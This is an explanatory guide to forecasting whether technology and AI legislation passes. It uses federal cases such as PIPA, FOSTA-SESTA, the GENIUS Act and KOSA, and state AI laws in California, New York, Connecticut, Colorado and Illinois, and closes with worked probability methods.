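The people who set the schedule made these statements, which proved wrong within days. Both men were announcing what they intended to do if their votes held, and the votes didn't hold. The cosponsors' reversals were better evidence because each one broke a public promise, which members seldom do. The seven million signatures were evidence that many voters were angry, but Hatch's announcement showed that the anger was changing votes.

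Reid said he expected a compromise "in the coming weeks," according to Next TV's *Reid Delays Vote on Protect IP Act*, while Patrick Leahy of Vermont, PIPA's sponsor, accused his colleagues of a "knee-jerk reaction." No compromise came, and neither chamber took up its bill again. In December 2020 Congress enacted one idea from SOPA, making it a felony to run a commercial service that streams pirated works. It passed the provision as part of a large spending bill, without a separate vote on it.

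The protest against PIPA had several advantages that opponents of other bills lack. PIPA was a stand-alone bill, so a senator could stop supporting it without giving up anything else. Reid had announced the date of the vote weeks ahead, which gave websites time to organize. Both parties were split on the bill, so neither party's leaders had much reason to insist on passing it.

### Opponents who lost

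Wyden tried to block the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA) with another hold in November 2017. The bill narrowed Section 230, a 1996 law he had helped write that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Under SESTA, states could prosecute websites that knowingly assisted sex trafficking, and victims could sue them.

Civil liberties groups warned that websites would delete legal speech to be safe. Sex workers said they would lose the sites they used to screen clients. The largest internet companies had opposed SESTA too, but their trade association began supporting it that same month, after the sponsors narrowed the bill's definition of helping traffickers.

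On February 27, 2018, the House took up a related bill, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). Members voted 308–107 to add SESTA's main provisions and then passed the combined bill 388–25. The Justice Department told the House that one part might be unconstitutional because it applied to past conduct. The Senate passed the bill unchanged on March 21, by 97–2, with only Wyden and Rand Paul against. President Trump signed it on April 11.

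Wyden had placed holds on both bills, but more than 60 senators had cosponsored SESTA, enough to end debate on their own. PIPA never had more than about 40 cosponsors. Overcoming a hold takes floor time, and the majority leader is much more willing to use it on a bill that already has the votes. Opposition to FOSTA was also harder to defend to voters, since any member who voted no could expect an advertisement accusing them of protecting sex traffickers.

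The CLOUD Act became law two days after that Senate vote, with even less chance for anyone to object. It lets American investigators with a warrant demand data that American companies store abroad, and some foreign governments request data directly from those companies. Two dozen civil liberties and human rights groups opposed it. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Facebook supported it, partly because they wanted to end a legal dispute over data stored abroad.

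No committee had voted on the CLOUD Act when congressional leaders put it into a 2,232-page spending bill, released on the evening of March 21, 2018. With federal funding about to run out, the House passed the bill the next day, 256–167, and the Senate passed it soon after midnight, 65–32. Neither chamber voted separately on the CLOUD Act.

Trump threatened to veto the spending bill that morning over immigration and border wall funding, not the CLOUD Act, but signed it in the afternoon. A forecaster in the CLOUD Act's last week needed to know little more than whether leaders had put it in the spending bill. The text became law about a day and a half after publication, so a forecaster who checked the news weekly could have missed the whole process.

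On March 5, 2024, two House members introduced a bill requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. Two days later TikTok urged its users to call Congress, and the calls overwhelmed some offices. That afternoon the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50–0, and the House passed it on March 13 under suspension of the rules.

TikTok's campaign resembled the 2012 protest but probably helped the bill's supporters. Members worried that a foreign government could use the app to influence Americans, and many took the calls as evidence that it could. The 2012 protesters included hundreds of websites, among them Wikipedia, while the 2024 protesters were mostly customers of the one company that the bill singled out. Two cases can't establish that this difference decided the outcomes, but it is a reason to consider whom legislators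 think they are hearing from.

The Senate moved more slowly. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer didn't commit to a vote, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, wanted changes. House leaders responded in April by extending the deadline for a sale from about six months to nine, with a possible three more. Cantwell then endorsed the bill. House leaders put the new version into that month's foreign aid package, which the Senate passed 79–18 on April 23. President Biden signed it the next day.

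The 352–65 House vote wasn't enough to make the TikTok bill law. The bill needed a change that satisfied a committee chair, and it had to be attached to legislation that the Senate wanted to pass. The case also shows that forecasting whether a bill will pass differs from forecasting its effect. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump, who had opposed a ban while the bill was pending, repeatedly delayed enforcing it after he took office.

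### Popular bills that never got the last vote they needed

In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) 91–3, together with a children's privacy bill. KOSA would require social media and game companies to let young users turn off features such as autoplay. Its most disputed part, the "duty of care," would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors.

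The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own version by voice vote that September. By November, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, and several important Republicans were telling reporters that the House was unlikely to pass the bill before the Congress ended, according to Communications Daily's *House Commerce Members Doubt Passage of Kids Online Safety Bill* (2024). On December 3, six senators, including Cantwell and Ted Cruz, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise asking for a vote. Axios' *Senators press House GOP leaders to pass kids online protections* (2024) reports that Republican leaders wanted to wait until the next year.

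The senators who wrote the letter led the committee responsible for the bill but had no power over the House floor. Johnson said publicly that he was worried about free speech, and he never scheduled the bill. It expired in January 2025.

In the summer of 2026 both chambers advanced versions of KOSA. On June 29 the House passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Leaders brought it up under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds vote, and it passed 267–117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). That was 11 votes more than it needed. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate's version, with the duty of care, by a unanimous voice vote.

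CT Mirror (2026) reports that the Senate sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, called the House bill "dead on arrival." They have a specific demand, and House leaders need the Senate to pass a bill. But the Senate version had 75 cosponsors, who had not been asked to vote on whether the House version was better than no bill. Some of them would probably accept it.

The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* describes two disputes already settled. The House had removed language that would have overridden state laws on children's safety, and had agreed to hold companies responsible for what they should know about a user's age, not just what they do know. The duty of care was harder to settle, and "everyone's dug in," said John Perrino of the Internet Society, who had followed the bill for five years.

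Even in the Senate, KOSA's passage was uncertain in 2026, despite a 91–3 vote for it two years earlier. If one senator objected, Majority Leader John Thune would have had to spend several days on cloture, and the Senate had few working days left. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that the Trump administration was offering to support KOSA and other online safety measures in exchange for blocking state AI laws. Trump met Cruz and Blackburn on July 20 but did not give a final endorsement to Blackburn's package, according to Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

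A forecasting question about whether "KOSA" will become law in this Congress needs to define "KOSA", because the House package would enact a law with that title but without the provision that Blackburn considers essential. If Congress passes neither version by January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

The Email Privacy Act had even less visible opposition. Under a 1986 law, investigators could get many emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. The bill required a warrant, and the House passed it 419–0 on April 27, 2016.

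In the Senate, the bill stalled in the Judiciary Committee. The committee's chair, Chuck Grassley, put it on the agenda, but other senators prepared amendments that its supporters found unacceptable. One, from John Cornyn of Texas, would have let the FBI obtain some records of people's internet use without a court order. In June the Senate sponsors, Patrick Leahy and Mike Lee, had the bill taken off the agenda because they preferred no bill to one with Cornyn's amendment.

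The Email Privacy Act passed the House 419–0 but did not become law. The Securities and Exchange Commission had objected for years that it would lose evidence in civil cases because it can't get warrants, and some senators shared its concerns. A unanimous vote can mean that members strongly support a bill, but it can also mean that nobody wants to explain a vote against it and everyone expects the other chamber to deal with the objections.

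The House passed the bill again by voice vote in February 2017, but the Senate did not act on it. In 2018 the House added it to the annual defense bill, and negotiators dropped it, though it had never lost a recorded vote.

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act met much better-organized resistance. Amy Klobuchar and Grassley's bill would have stopped the largest online platforms from favoring their own products over those of companies that rely on the platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16–6 in January 2022, with five Republicans in favor. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta fought it, and industry groups spent heavily on television ads against it.

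Schumer said he supported the bill and planned a vote by early summer. In June four Democratic senators asked Klobuchar to change it, saying it could stop platforms from removing harmful content. In July Schumer reportedly told donors the bill didn't have 60 votes. Klobuchar said it did, but the Senate never voted on it, so neither claim was tested.

Schumer's explanation is plausible. The Senate was split 50–50, so even with every Democrat the bill needed ten Republicans, and five had voted for it in committee. But a leader who wanted to avoid dividing his party before an election could give the same explanation. Whatever the reason, weeks without a date after a public promise to hold a vote should lower the forecast probability.

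Congress did pass smaller antitrust changes. In December 2022 it raised the fees for reviewing large mergers and gave state attorneys general more control over where courts hear their antitrust cases, attaching both changes to the annual spending bill.

### How a bloc of Democrats changed the GENIUS Act

In 2025 the Senate blocked the GENIUS Act on a procedural vote, then passed it less than six weeks later. The act sets federal rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The Senate Banking Committee had approved the bill in March with some Democratic support.

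On May 3, nine Democratic senators announced that they would be "unable to vote for cloture" on the current text of the stablecoin bill. Their statement, published by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2025), lists the changes they wanted, including stronger rules on money laundering and foreign issuers. They also argued that Congress should regulate stablecoins, because consumers have no protection without a law.

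Thune held the vote anyway on May 8, and the motion failed 48–49. Every Democrat present voted no, as did the Republicans Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. Thune also voted no, which let him bring the bill back more easily, according to IFC Review's *Senate vote to advance crypto bill fails after bipartisan talks stall* (2025). A majority leader's last-minute no vote should therefore not be counted as opposition to the bill.

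The Republicans had 53 seats and two firm opponents, so they needed nine Democrats. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, was the bill's most prominent critic and had urged her colleagues to block it. CBS News' *Senate passes landmark crypto regulation bill with bipartisan support* reports that she said "this weak bill is worse than no bill at all." She and the nine voted the same way on May 8, but she preferred current law to the bill that Republicans were likely to offer, while the nine were willing to support a somewhat stronger bill, which Republicans could write.

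The negotiators strengthened protections for stablecoin holders when an issuer goes bankrupt, told the Treasury to write rules for monitoring suspicious transactions, and limited stablecoins from large technology companies. They did not stop the president's family from profiting from stablecoins, which was the Democrats' most publicized complaint after a company linked to the family issued one. The nine senators had left the president's business interests off their May 3 list, which in hindsight was a good sign that they would settle without a provision on them.

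The Senate voted 66–32 on May 19 to take up the bill, with 16 Democrats in favor, and passed it 68–30 on June 17, with support from 18 Democrats. White compared the two roll calls in *GENIUS Act (stablecoin bill) has passed the Senate*. Eight of the nine senators who had made the threat voted for final passage. Six of the nine had voted yes in May. In June, John Hickenlooper, Andy Kim and Raphael Warnock also voted yes, and Lisa Blunt Rochester switched from yes to no.

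Thune had planned to let senators offer amendments freely. He changed his mind after Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, proposed one on credit card fees that threatened to sink the bill. Senators had filed more than 100 amendments, and Warren told Democrats to withhold their support unless they got votes on them. The Democrats who had won changes in private didn't insist on votes, because once the negotiators reached a deal, an open debate could only put it at risk.

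In the House, the objections came from the right. On July 15, thirteen Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the special rule for the GENIUS Act and two other cryptocurrency bills, 196–223. Minutes earlier, Republicans had held together to end debate on the rule, 211–210.

According to E&E News' *Hard-liners tank procedural vote for crypto, spending bills*, the rebels wanted to combine the three cryptocurrency bills. One bill would have barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, which conservatives feared the government could use to watch people's spending. Combining the bills would have sent the GENIUS Act back to the Senate, where it might have lost Democratic votes it needed because of the added provisions.

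That evening Trump met with holdouts in the Oval Office and announced that 11 of the 12 he needed had agreed to vote yes. Bargaining continued for another day. On July 16 the House agreed to reconsider the vote, 215–211, and adopted the same rule 217–212, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 3633*. Leaders promised the holdouts that they would put the digital currency ban in the annual defense bill. The House passed the GENIUS Act 308–122 on July 17, without amendments, and Trump signed it the next day. The final defense bill in December did not include the ban.

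The Senate Democrats made their threat while the bill was still open to changes, and they got the text changed. By the time the House voted, changing the bill would have endangered it, so leaders responded to the House Republicans' threat by promising them something outside the bill, and didn't keep the promise. The president also had more influence over those Republicans than over Senate Democrats.

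The failed votes in May and July were reasons to doubt when the bill would pass more than whether it would. Both times, the leaders wanted the bill, the holdouts were demanding something less than its defeat, and more than a year remained in the Congress.

### Nine cases side by side

The table adds the 2025 ban on state AI laws to the earlier bills. The third column shows what the leader or chair who controlled the next step said or did beforehand.

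| Bill | Visible opponents | Gatekeeper's stance beforehand | Vehicle | Separate vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPA and SOPA, 2012 | Websites, millions of users, a growing number of senators | Reid and Smith promised to go ahead | Stand-alone bills | Reid scheduled one, then postponed it | Died |
| Email Privacy Act, 2016 | Few in public; a federal agency and some senators | Grassley put it on his committee's agenda | Stand-alone bill | House 419–0; none in the Senate | Died |
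| FOSTA-SESTA, 2018 | Civil liberties groups, sex workers, two senators | In favor | Stand-alone bill | Both chambers | Law |
| CLOUD Act, 2018 | Civil liberties groups, a few members | In favor | Spending bill | None | Law |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act, 2022 | Big technology companies, some Democrats | Schumer said he would hold a vote | Stand-alone bill | Committee only | Died |
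| TikTok law, 2024 | TikTok, its users, Trump | House leaders in favor; Senate leaders cautious | Foreign aid package | House 352–65; none in the Senate | Law, with a longer deadline |
| KOSA, 2024 | Technology companies, civil liberties groups, three senators | Johnson objected to the text | Stand-alone bill | Senate 91–3; none in the House | Died |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Governors, attorneys general, four Republican senators | Guthrie and Cruz in favor | Reconciliation bill | Senate 99–1 to remove it | Removed |
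| GENIUS Act, 2025 | Warren, a bloc of Democrats, 13 House Republicans | Thune and Johnson in favor | Stand-alone bill | Both chambers | Law, with changes |

Four of the nine bills in the table (44%) became law, compared with about 3% of all introduced bills, even counting those enacted inside other bills. The difference comes mostly from how bills become famous. Reporters cover a technology bill when it has a real chance of passing, and people remember it if it passed or failed dramatically. The table omits the far more typical bill, which a committee chair ignores for two years without holding a hearing. It also omits riders that passed before anyone objected.

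These cases can't show how much loud opposition matters because nearly all of the bills faced it. A fair comparison would also need similar bills that didn't.

The third column looks more useful, but it covers very few cases. Counting the TikTok law by the House leaders' stance, seven measures had the gatekeeper's support, and four of them became law. Even if those seven were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. Only Johnson openly objected to a bill beforehand, and one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

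Hindsight also affects the coding. Reid and Schumer each promised a vote on their bills and never held it. Coding them as opponents for that reason would make the gatekeeper's stance look like a nearly perfect predictor, because a bill that never gets a vote can't pass by itself. A forecaster in January 2012 had only Reid's promise. The separate-vote column has a similar problem, since a stand-alone bill that has passed both chambers in the same form is nearly law already.

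A single case is still enough to disprove a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. A 419–0 vote in one chamber doesn't guarantee a vote in the other, and a bill can fail a cloture vote and become law the same summer. Forecasters can also learn from these cases what to look for, such as cosponsors withdrawing from a bill or a list of demands that leaves out the critics' main complaint.

Estimating how often widely cosponsored bills become law requires a different sample. A researcher could list every bill that had at least 40 Senate cosponsors on a fixed date, such as one year into each Congress since 2001, and count how many became law on their own or inside another bill. The list would include PIPA only if it had 40 cosponsors by that date, and it would include dozens of little-known bills.

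## State legislatures and governors

State legislators introduced well over 1,000 bills about AI in 2025, and more than 100 became law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). That is roughly one in ten, several times the rate in Congress, so forecasters should start with a much higher probability for a state bill than for a federal one.

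In most states, fewer people can stop a bill than in Congress. Few state senates have anything like the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold, so a bill that chamber leaders want usually needs only a majority. But governors tend to be a bigger obstacle than presidents. Many bargain over a bill's text before signing it, and legislatures seldom override a veto; California's hasn't done so in more than four decades. Most legislatures also meet for only part of the year, so leaders can kill a bill by not bringing it up before the session ends.

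California, New York, Connecticut, Colorado and Illinois have fought over major AI bills since 2024. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in each state, so governors who objected were objecting to their own party's bills.

### California's suspense file

California's leaders hold bills back through the appropriations committees, which review what bills would cost. The process has five steps in each chamber:

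1. A policy committee approves the bill and sends it to the Appropriations Committee if it would cost the state money. Roughly 80% of bills take this route, according to Capitol Weekly.
2. Appropriations holds a hearing on the cost. Under the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure*, witnesses may discuss the bill's merits only if a committee member asks.
3. If the cost reaches a set amount, the committee puts the bill on the suspense file, a list of bills awaiting a decision. The Senate's threshold is $50,000 in any year from the state's general fund, and the Assembly's is $150,000.
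4. Over the following weeks, the chair and other lawmakers decide privately which bills will survive. Lobbyists and the governor's staff press their views.
5. In May and again in August, the committee announces all its decisions at one fast hearing. It approves a bill, approves it with amendments, or holds it, which usually kills it.

In April 2025 the Assembly committee moved 82 bills to the suspense file in under two minutes (CalMatters 2025). In May 2026 the Senate committee held 90 of 332 bills and the Assembly committee held 169 of 637, about 27% each (CalMatters 2026). *Outcomes of the Appropriations Suspense Hearings*, a summary by CSAC, the state's association of counties, reports that the committees held about a quarter of 854 bills at the final hearings of one session. A costly bill has to get through once in each chamber. If each committee held a quarter of its bills at random,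 56% would get through both.

The committees' decisions leave almost no record of who objected. Of the 2,403 California bills that died in the two-year session ending in 2024, only 25 lost because a majority voted no. Corey Jackson, an assemblyman whose child tax credit bill died on the file, told CalMatters that members often don't know who killed a bill.

A forecaster therefore has to look for indirect evidence. Some Democrats accused Governor Gavin Newsom's administration of inflating its cost estimates in 2024 to kill health bills it disliked, which the administration denied. An unexpectedly high estimate from the governor's finance department is at least a reason to ask whether he wants the bill. The committee chair's views matter more than other members'.

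AI bills go through the same process. In 2025 the committees postponed two of them until the next year, according to LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices*. One would require independent AI auditors to register with the state, and the other would require human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to publish how they would prevent catastrophes and when they would shut a model down, and made them liable for major harm if they skipped the required precautions.

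Google and other large companies opposed California's AI bill. On August 15, 2024, eight California Democrats in the U.S. House, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to veto it. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that they argued the methods for assessing AI risks were "still in their infancy."

California legislators largely ignored the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, who had no vote on the bill. On the day of the members' letter, the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11–3 to release the bill from the suspense file with amendments. Lofgren and a colleague then wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Nine days later, Rivas voted for the bill, which passed the Assembly 48–16. The Senate had approved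 an earlier version 32–1 and accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

On September 17 Newsom said he was worried that the AI bill could have a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He usually avoids commenting on pending bills, as PYMNTS noted that summer, so forecasters could learn more from this remark than from a similar one by a governor who comments often. He also said he was undecided, and a week later the law firm Gibson Dunn still considered the outcome unclear in *Regulating the Future* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

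Lofgren's group got the result it wanted and may have helped bring it about. But a forecaster who used the letter to predict legislators' votes would have been wrong at every stage until the bill reached Newsom.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) criticized the bill for singling out models by cost and computing power instead of by the risks of how people use them. He also wrote that safety rules were necessary and that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He then convened experts to recommend rules.

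Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's June 2025 report. The bill requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener).

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it still singles out the largest models by computing power, which was his main published complaint about SB 1047. The important differences were probably that SB 53 lacked liability and that his own experts had recommended most of its contents. A veto message is good evidence that a governor opposes that bill, but the reasons in it are an unreliable guide to what he will sign.

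Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Meta called it a positive step, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. On September 24, 2025, Newsom said a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance." His office wouldn't say which bill he meant, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). He signed SB 53 five days later, exactly a year after the SB 1047 veto.

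### New York's second negotiation

New York's governor can get a bill rewritten after the legislature has passed it. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) explains the procedure, known as a chapter amendment. The governor negotiates changes in private with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors, then signs the original bill. In return, the sponsors promise that both chambers will pass a second bill in the next session to make the changes.

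New York Governor Kathy Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors. By December 23, 2025, she had vetoed 140 of the 856 bills passed that year (16%) and negotiated changes to another 88 (10%), according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). About 60 of the vetoed bills had passed unanimously, with more than enough votes to override her, but overrides are unheard of in Albany.

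The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the New York Senate 58–1 on June 12, 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. Governor Kathy Hochul later proposed replacing its text with a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53, and reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. Sponsors thought the replacement weakened the bill too much, and the talks seemed stuck at first, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the act on December 19 after the two sides agreed on changes.

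| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as Hochul accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, plus smaller models trained to imitate them | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Unsafe models | Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers must report on catastrophic risks, with no ban on release |
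| Serious incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Report to a new state office within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

City & State notes that the revenue test could leave out well-funded developers with little income, while MultiState thinks both versions cover the most advanced developers. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days. Most of the rest of the final law followed her proposal, so her opening offer predicted it much better than the 58–1 vote did.

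Hochul signed the second bill on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). For three months, the text she had signed earlier still contained fines that everyone involved had agreed to cut. So a forecasting question on whether New York would enact fines of at least $10 million for AI developers by the end of 2025 could have resolved yes.

The New York Senate also passed S1169, a bill against discrimination by AI systems, on June 12. The Assembly sent it to its Rules Committee, and the session ended without a floor vote, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature*, so Hochul did not have to sign or veto it.

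### Connecticut's veto threats

In 2024 and 2025, the Connecticut Senate passed an AI bill sponsored by James Maroney, a Democrat. Both times, Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it because he worried it would drive technology companies out of the state. CT Mirror reports that the House did not take up the 2025 bill after the threat.

House leaders had limited time before the session ended and little reason to spend it on a bill that Lamont had promised to veto. Counting vetoes misses these defeats, so it understates how much a governor's opposition matters.

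In 2026, Maroney and Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont reached a deal on SB 5 that persuaded House leaders to hold a vote, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. The IBTimes UK headline described heavy Republican opposition, but the bill passed the House 131–17 and the Senate 32–4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Lamont announced on June 2 that he had signed it. His office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) describes him as one of the bill's writers, along with Maroney and the state attorney general.

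Maroney sponsored all three bills, and the Senate passed them with similar votes each year, but a forecaster who followed Lamont's position would have anticipated the change in 2026.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

Governor Jared Polis had reservations about Colorado's 2024 AI act but signed it anyway. The act required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Polis asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

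Colorado legislators couldn't agree on a revision of the state's AI law in the regular 2025 session, and a special session that year only delayed the law until June 30, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In October 2025 Governor Jared Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in March 2026. The legislature adopted it nearly word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

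The leaders of both chambers sponsored the new bill, SB 26-189, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. It removed the duty of care and will take effect on January 1, 2027, so the 2024 act will never take effect.

Polis got roughly what he wanted, but it took two years. Before he signed the 2024 act, he could have stopped it with a veto. Afterward, he needed majorities in both chambers to change it, and legislators who liked the law could preserve it by doing nothing. Hochul avoided this problem by getting legislators to agree to her changes before she signed.

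A lawsuit also helped Polis. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the act, the U.S. Justice Department joined, and a federal court halted enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). It is hard to tell whether legislators would have accepted the rewrite that spring without the lawsuit. A governor's complaint about a law he has already signed is good evidence of the direction of future changes but weak evidence of their timing.

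### Whose objection to count

Illinois had the least conflict. Its legislature modeled SB 315 on California's and New York's laws and added annual independent audits of large AI developers. The Senate passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits* (2026), which credits NBC News for the votes. On the day of the House vote, Governor JB Pritzker announced that he would sign the bill, according to Varona's *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (2026). He signed it on July 6.

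| Bill | Prominent critics besides the governor | Governor's position before the outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Members of Congress, technology companies | Worried about a "chilling effect" | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Business groups | Apparently in favor | Law |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Technology companies | Wanted California's text | Law, mostly rewritten |
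| Connecticut AI bill, 2025 | Business groups | Threatened a veto | No House vote |
| Connecticut SB 5, 2026 | Some Republicans | Negotiated the text | Law |
| Colorado AI act, 2024 | Technology companies | Signed it but wanted changes | Replaced in 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Few | Promised to sign | Law |

The governor's position matched the outcome every time, while some bills with prominent critics passed and others failed. An objection from the person who must sign or schedule a bill therefore deserves far more weight than one from a legislator with a single vote, and a member of Congress has no vote in a state legislature.

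Seven well-known cases can't show how reliable this rule is. Colorado's governor took a mixed position, which leaves six cases, and an indicator that was right only two-thirds of the time would still get all six right about 9% of the time. Some of the statements also came late. Pritzker made his promise after the legislature had finished, when a forecaster should already have been confident that the bill would become law.

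How firmly the governor speaks also matters. Lamont made a veto threat that would have been embarrassing to abandon, while Newsom expressed doubts and kept both options open. Suppose a governor vetoes 16% of bills, as Hochul did in 2025, and voices doubts like Newsom's before 60% of vetoes and 10% of signings. Such doubts should then raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a veto from 16% to 53%. A specific threat should raise it much further, unless the governor has listed changes that legislators are willing to make.

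On July 8, 2026, Connecticut's Senate leaders said they would seek a law like Illinois's in 2027 (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law*, 2026). The state Senate has passed an AI bill three years in a row, so their support should barely change a forecast of whether such a law is enacted. A commitment from the House speaker to hold a vote, or from the governor to sign the bill, would change it a lot.

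## Turning statements and procedure into a probability

A governor's veto threat, a senator's attack on a rider and a committee chair's silence are evidence about different steps a provision must pass. A forecaster can use all three without counting the same opposition twice by listing the remaining steps, estimating the probability of each, and using each piece of evidence to adjust only the estimates for the steps it concerns.

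### Multiplying the steps

The chance that a provision becomes law through a particular bill is

P(it enters the bill) × P(it survives each later stage, given that it survived the one before) × P(Congress enacts the bill, given that the provision is still in it)

Here is the calculation for an AI rider whose sponsors want it in the annual defense bill. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before it |
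|---|---|
| At least one chamber's version includes the rider | 40% |
| Negotiators keep it in the final text | 30% |
| The final text becomes law | 97% |
| All three | 12% |

Sponsors who fail with the defense bill may try again with a spending bill. If they have a 5% chance there after the first failure, their overall chance rises from 12% to about 16%. A forecaster who treated the spending bill as an independent attempt with the same 12% chance would get about 23%, which is too high, because whoever made the negotiators drop the rider will usually still object a few weeks later.

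The opposite mistake is to set the probability of each step too low. In August 2015 Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He supposed a 50% chance at each stage, which made the overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start.

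If a committee approves a chip bill 42–0, its leaders are less likely to veto the same language in December than they seemed before the vote. Multiplying the probabilities of each step as if they were independent ignores this, and the error grows with the number of steps. Eight steps at 80% each come to only 17%. It is safer to use three or four steps, each a point where somebody could stop a provision, and then compare the product with how often similar provisions have become law.

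### What one statement changes

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change after a statement:

odds of a "no" vote after the statement = odds before × (how often real opponents make such a statement ÷ how often bluffers do)

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. A bluffer here is anyone who would make the statement and then vote the other way, including a member who sincerely means it but cares more about something else. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

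Suppose a Republican senator has not yet spoken about an AI provision, and a forecaster gives her a 20% chance of voting to strike it. The table shows how different signals would change that estimate, again with illustrative inputs.

| Signal | Among senators who will vote to strike | Among senators who won't | Likelihood ratio | New chance that she votes to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticizes the provision to reporters | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
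| Announces that she will vote to strike it | 40% | 4% | 10 | 71% |
| Files an amendment to strike it | 15% | 0.5% | 30 | 88% |
| Has made no comment by the week of the vote | 30% | 75% | 0.4 | 9% |

Few real opponents file an amendment, but hardly anyone else does, so filing one is the strongest signal in the table. An angry tone helps the forecast only if bluffers tend to sound less angry than real opponents.

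The same remark changes the forecast of her vote on the whole bill much less. If she starts with a 2% chance of voting against the bill over this provision, and senators who would do so are again three times as likely as others to criticize the provision to reporters, her chance rises to only 6%.

Repeated statements are easy to overcount. A senator who has attacked a provision once will probably do so again whenever a reporter asks, whatever she intends to do, so her later remarks have ratios close to 1. If a forecaster treated five critical remarks as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 3, they would take the senator from 20% to 98%. A letter she signs with colleagues who have already objected also adds little evidence.

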